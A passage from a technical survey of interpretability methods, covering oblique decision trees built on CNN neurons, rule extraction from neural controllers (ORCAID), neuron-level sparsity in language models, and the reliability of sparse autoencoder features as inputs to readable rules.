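In ordinary TAO, splits near the root use far more neurons than those near the leaves. Each node minimises its total loss plus a penalty on its weights. The total loss grows with the number of cases but the penalty does not, so at a root with 60,000 images the penalty counts a tenth as much per image as at a node with 6,000. *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees* (Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, 2025) corrects this by multiplying the penalty at each node by Nᵅ, where N is the number of cases that reach the node. At α = 0 the method is ordinary TAO, and at α = 1 the penalty per case is the same at every node.

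They used a small network, LeNet-5, on the Fashion-MNIST images of clothes. Their best tree has α = 1 and 12 leaves for the ten classes. Its root uses 122 of the 400 neurons, compared with 341 in a tree with α = −0.25. Harder distinctions need more neurons, from 32 for telling trainers from bags to 193 for telling coats from shirts.

Their comparison with threshold trees separates the effect of the splits from that of the training, which few of the benchmark studies did. On the same neurons, CART had a test error of 23.4 per cent with 5,567 nodes, and threshold trees trained with TAO had 21.8 per cent with 4,400 nodes. The oblique tree, also trained with TAO, had an error of 11.7 per cent with 23 nodes. Better training therefore cut the error by less than two percentage points, and oblique splits cut it by about ten more. This is one of the clearest cases for oblique splits, and combining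 the attributes lost little meaning because each had little on its own.

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán also show where in an image the evidence for a split comes from. Each neuron in this kind of network receives input from only one patch of the image, so they add up the patches, weighted by the split's weights, to make a map. For the split between trainers and bags, the map is darkest at the top left, where a bag has a corner and a shoe has a gap. The network had misclassified one oddly shaped bag as a shoe, and when the researchers drew in the missing corner, both the network and the tree classified it correctly. The map doesn't show what a neuron responds to within its patch, so that remains a guess.

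### Rules for neural controllers

Rules can also describe a network in terms of its inputs, which is more promising when those inputs are named physical quantities. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks that have learned by trial and error to control simulated machines. These networks output a continuous action, such as how hard to accelerate. The method has four steps.

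1. Run the network and record the situations that arise. Group similar ones, add small random changes so that common situations don't dominate, and note the network's action in each.
2. Grow an oblique tree with a linear formula for the action in each leaf.
3. Merge neighbouring leaves when one formula fits both, and drop weights that contribute little.
4. Let the rules control the machine, add the situations in which their actions differ most from the network's, and refit.

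In the Mountain Car task, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Controlling the car with two rules gets as much reward as using the network. The rules set the acceleration to 0.8x + 0.4 if any of three linear conditions holds, and to 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9 otherwise, where x is the car's position and v is its velocity.

For the other tasks, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report the size of the model, measured mainly by its non-zero weights and conditions, rather than the number of rules. For each method, the table gives the smallest model that earned at least 90 per cent of the network's reward, with its size in brackets. An asterisk marks a method that never reached 90 per cent, and the entry is then its best result. Cubist is an older program whose rules combine threshold conditions with linear formulas.

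| Task | ORCAID | Cubist | Threshold tree |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mountain car | 91% (18) | 94% (28) | 99% (185) |
| Pendulum | 92% (59) | 91% (159) | 91% (1,000) |
| Inverted pendulum | 92% (13) | 101% (4) | 92% (1,311) |
| Inverted double pendulum | 103% (146) | 69%* (1,600) | 5%* (200) |
| Swimmer | 90% (62) | 95% (200) | 91% (1,200) |
| Lunar lander | 90% (316) | 90% (1,416) | 39%* (2,700) |
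| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 90% (700) | 94% (1,800) | 18%* (4,200) |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 82%* (956) | 81%* (4,800) | 56%* (3,000) |
| Half cheetah (running robot) | 84%* (3,215) | 86%* (10,700) | 47%* (4,600) |

The threshold trees lack both oblique conditions and formulas, since their leaves contain only constants. Their size is also somewhat inflated, because Lopez-Miguel and colleagues count every input at each leaf, even inputs that the path to that leaf never tests. Cubist is the better control because it has the formulas but not the oblique conditions. ORCAID's models are smaller than Cubist's on eight of the nine tasks. The exception is the inverted pendulum, where a single linear formula with no conditions matched the network.

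Fidelity, or how closely the rules reproduce the network's actions, follows a similar pattern. On the inverted double pendulum, the mean squared error was about 0.012 for ORCAID and Cubist and 0.042 for the threshold tree. On the half cheetah, Cubist's larger models had a lower error than ORCAID's, at 0.039 against 0.051. A low error doesn't guarantee a good reward, because small errors can add up over a run until the machine falls over.

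Named inputs help the reader only up to a point. One rule for the swimmer, a jointed simulated robot, begins with a weighted sum of five angles and speeds. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use the largest weights and a picture of the robot to infer that the condition probably identifies the power stroke, but they did not test whether other people could do this. They had six language models score the rules for interpretability, and ORCAID's mostly scored higher, which is weak evidence about human readers. A half-cheetah model with over 3,000 parameters is not readable under any of the standards used so far.

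### Single neurons or mixed directions in language models

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer. Researchers would like to read these numbers as concepts, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated ones. A common explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*, which holds that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction. The list of numbers x is then approximately

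x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ,

where each f is the direction of one concept, each a is the strength of that concept, and nearly all the a's are zero for any given text. If this is right, a threshold on one neuron picks up a mixture of concepts, and testing for a single concept requires a weighted sum of many neurons. That test is an oblique split.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that single neurons are better units than this suggests. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "the parents". They ranked neurons by their influence on the choice, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average values. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved the choice almost completely, and setting only those 200 to their averages almost removed it. Researchers need about the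 same number of units when they use learned features.

Earlier studies had found neurons much worse, partly because they measured each layer after it had mixed its neurons together. Measuring before the mixing reduced the number of units needed by a factor of about 100. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the network applies a curved function to each neuron separately before mixing them. A rotation at that point would change what the network computes, so training may align useful quantities with individual neurons. After the mixing, there is no such reason for them to align with any particular axis.

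Other recent work supports this. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence from Tigges and colleagues of similarly sparse computation in Qwen3.6, a newer model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) calls many of the features learned by one popular method "neurons in disguise". But even if a behaviour depends on only 200 neurons, some of them may also respond to other things. The grammar result shows that few neurons matter for one choice, but not that a reader could say what each one means.

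### Sparse autoencoders as a feature transformation

A *sparse autoencoder* tries to recover the concept directions from data. It computes a large number of new features from the network's internal values and rebuilds those values from the features. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises active features, so only a few are active at once. In the basic design, feature j is

zⱼ = max(0, eⱼ·x + bⱼ),

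where eⱼ is a list of learned weights and bⱼ a learned constant. For any positive t, the condition "zⱼ is at least t" is the same as "eⱼ·x is at least t − bⱼ". A threshold on one feature is therefore an oblique split on the network's internal values, as with the lender's variable z. If the feature corresponds to a concept, such as legal terminology, the condition is readable again.

Testing a learned feature only appears to make a rule simpler. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. A rule that tests one of these features has one non-zero weight by the usual count, but the feature's definition contains another 2,304. The reader can ignore those weights only if the feature's label is right.

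Korznikov and colleagues first tested whether autoencoders find the right features in synthetic data, where the true features are known. They generated the data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, some directions were active much more often than others. Four leading designs each reconstructed the data fairly well, explaining 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequently active, so good reconstruction does not guarantee that an autoencoder has features for rare concepts.

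Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with partly random ones. In one of the partly random versions, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point.

| Test | Trained | Partly random |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features, scored automatically | 0.90 | 0.87 |
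| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results cast more doubt on the tests than on the features. "Close" allowed an angle of up to 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room to learn in 2,304 dimensions, so the partly random features may have picked up real structure. But we can't conclude from a high score on these tests that an autoencoder has found the concepts the network uses.

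Another problem is that retraining a sparse autoencoder can change the features it learns. *ClasSAE* (2026) cites a paper by Paulo and Belrose titled "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features". *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that autoencoders can behave similarly without having reproducible features. A feature that disappears at the next retraining can't gain a meaning through use the way Altman's Z-score did.

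The list of features is also incomplete. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses an autoencoder with 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Just over half of London's 32 boroughs seemed to have their own feature. A rule about any other borough would have to combine several features or leave that borough out.

### Rules over learned features

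*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes close to building a rule set from such features. It studies an agent that sorts shapes into buckets. The paper describes each concept by a group of features joined by OR, so the concept counts as present when any of them is strongly active. One feature, for example, was active for successful moves of squares to bucket 2. The features recovered both general concepts and specific actions, but the test covered only two closely related sorting rules. Joining features by OR can also hide redundancy among them.

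In larger models, a single feature often accounts for too little of the decision to support a short rule. *The Culture Within* (2026) examined whether language models follow or resist a stated social norm that conflicts with the country in question. In Llama and Gemma, the best single feature predicted the response with scores of 0.62 and 0.66. All the active features together reached 0.72 and 0.79, and the full internal state reached 0.78 and 0.83. A threshold on one feature would therefore lose a good deal of accuracy, and even all the features together miss some of the predictive information in the internal state. Qwen was the only model in which a few features accounted for most of the decision.

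When the researchers changed features in Qwen while it was writing its answer, the response changed much less than the features' predictive power suggested. A rule over such features might predict the model's behaviour correctly and still be wrong about what would change it. Combining features adds to the uncertainty, because the effect of two features together need not equal the sum of their separate effects. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out that later layers can make them reinforce or suppress each other.

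Even for prediction, the labels have to be right. Researchers usually have a language model label each feature, then test whether the label is enough to tell which texts activate it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), the median accuracy was 0.75 for whole sentences and 0.76 for individual words or word parts. Suppose a rule joins three features with AND, and a reader relying on the labels judges each one correctly 75 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the reader judges all three correctly only 42 per cent of the time. A threshold on income avoids this problem because the reader can look up the applicant's income.

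*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool that can give better evidence for a feature's label, in a model that sorts news articles by topic. If a feature seems to respond to sports statistics, the user can read the passages that activate it most, type in new text to see whether it responds, and see how the predicted topic changes as the feature becomes stronger. Checking each feature this way takes time, and the ImageNet tree with one leaf per class, which looks simple with its 15 splits, would need such a check for 408 neurons.
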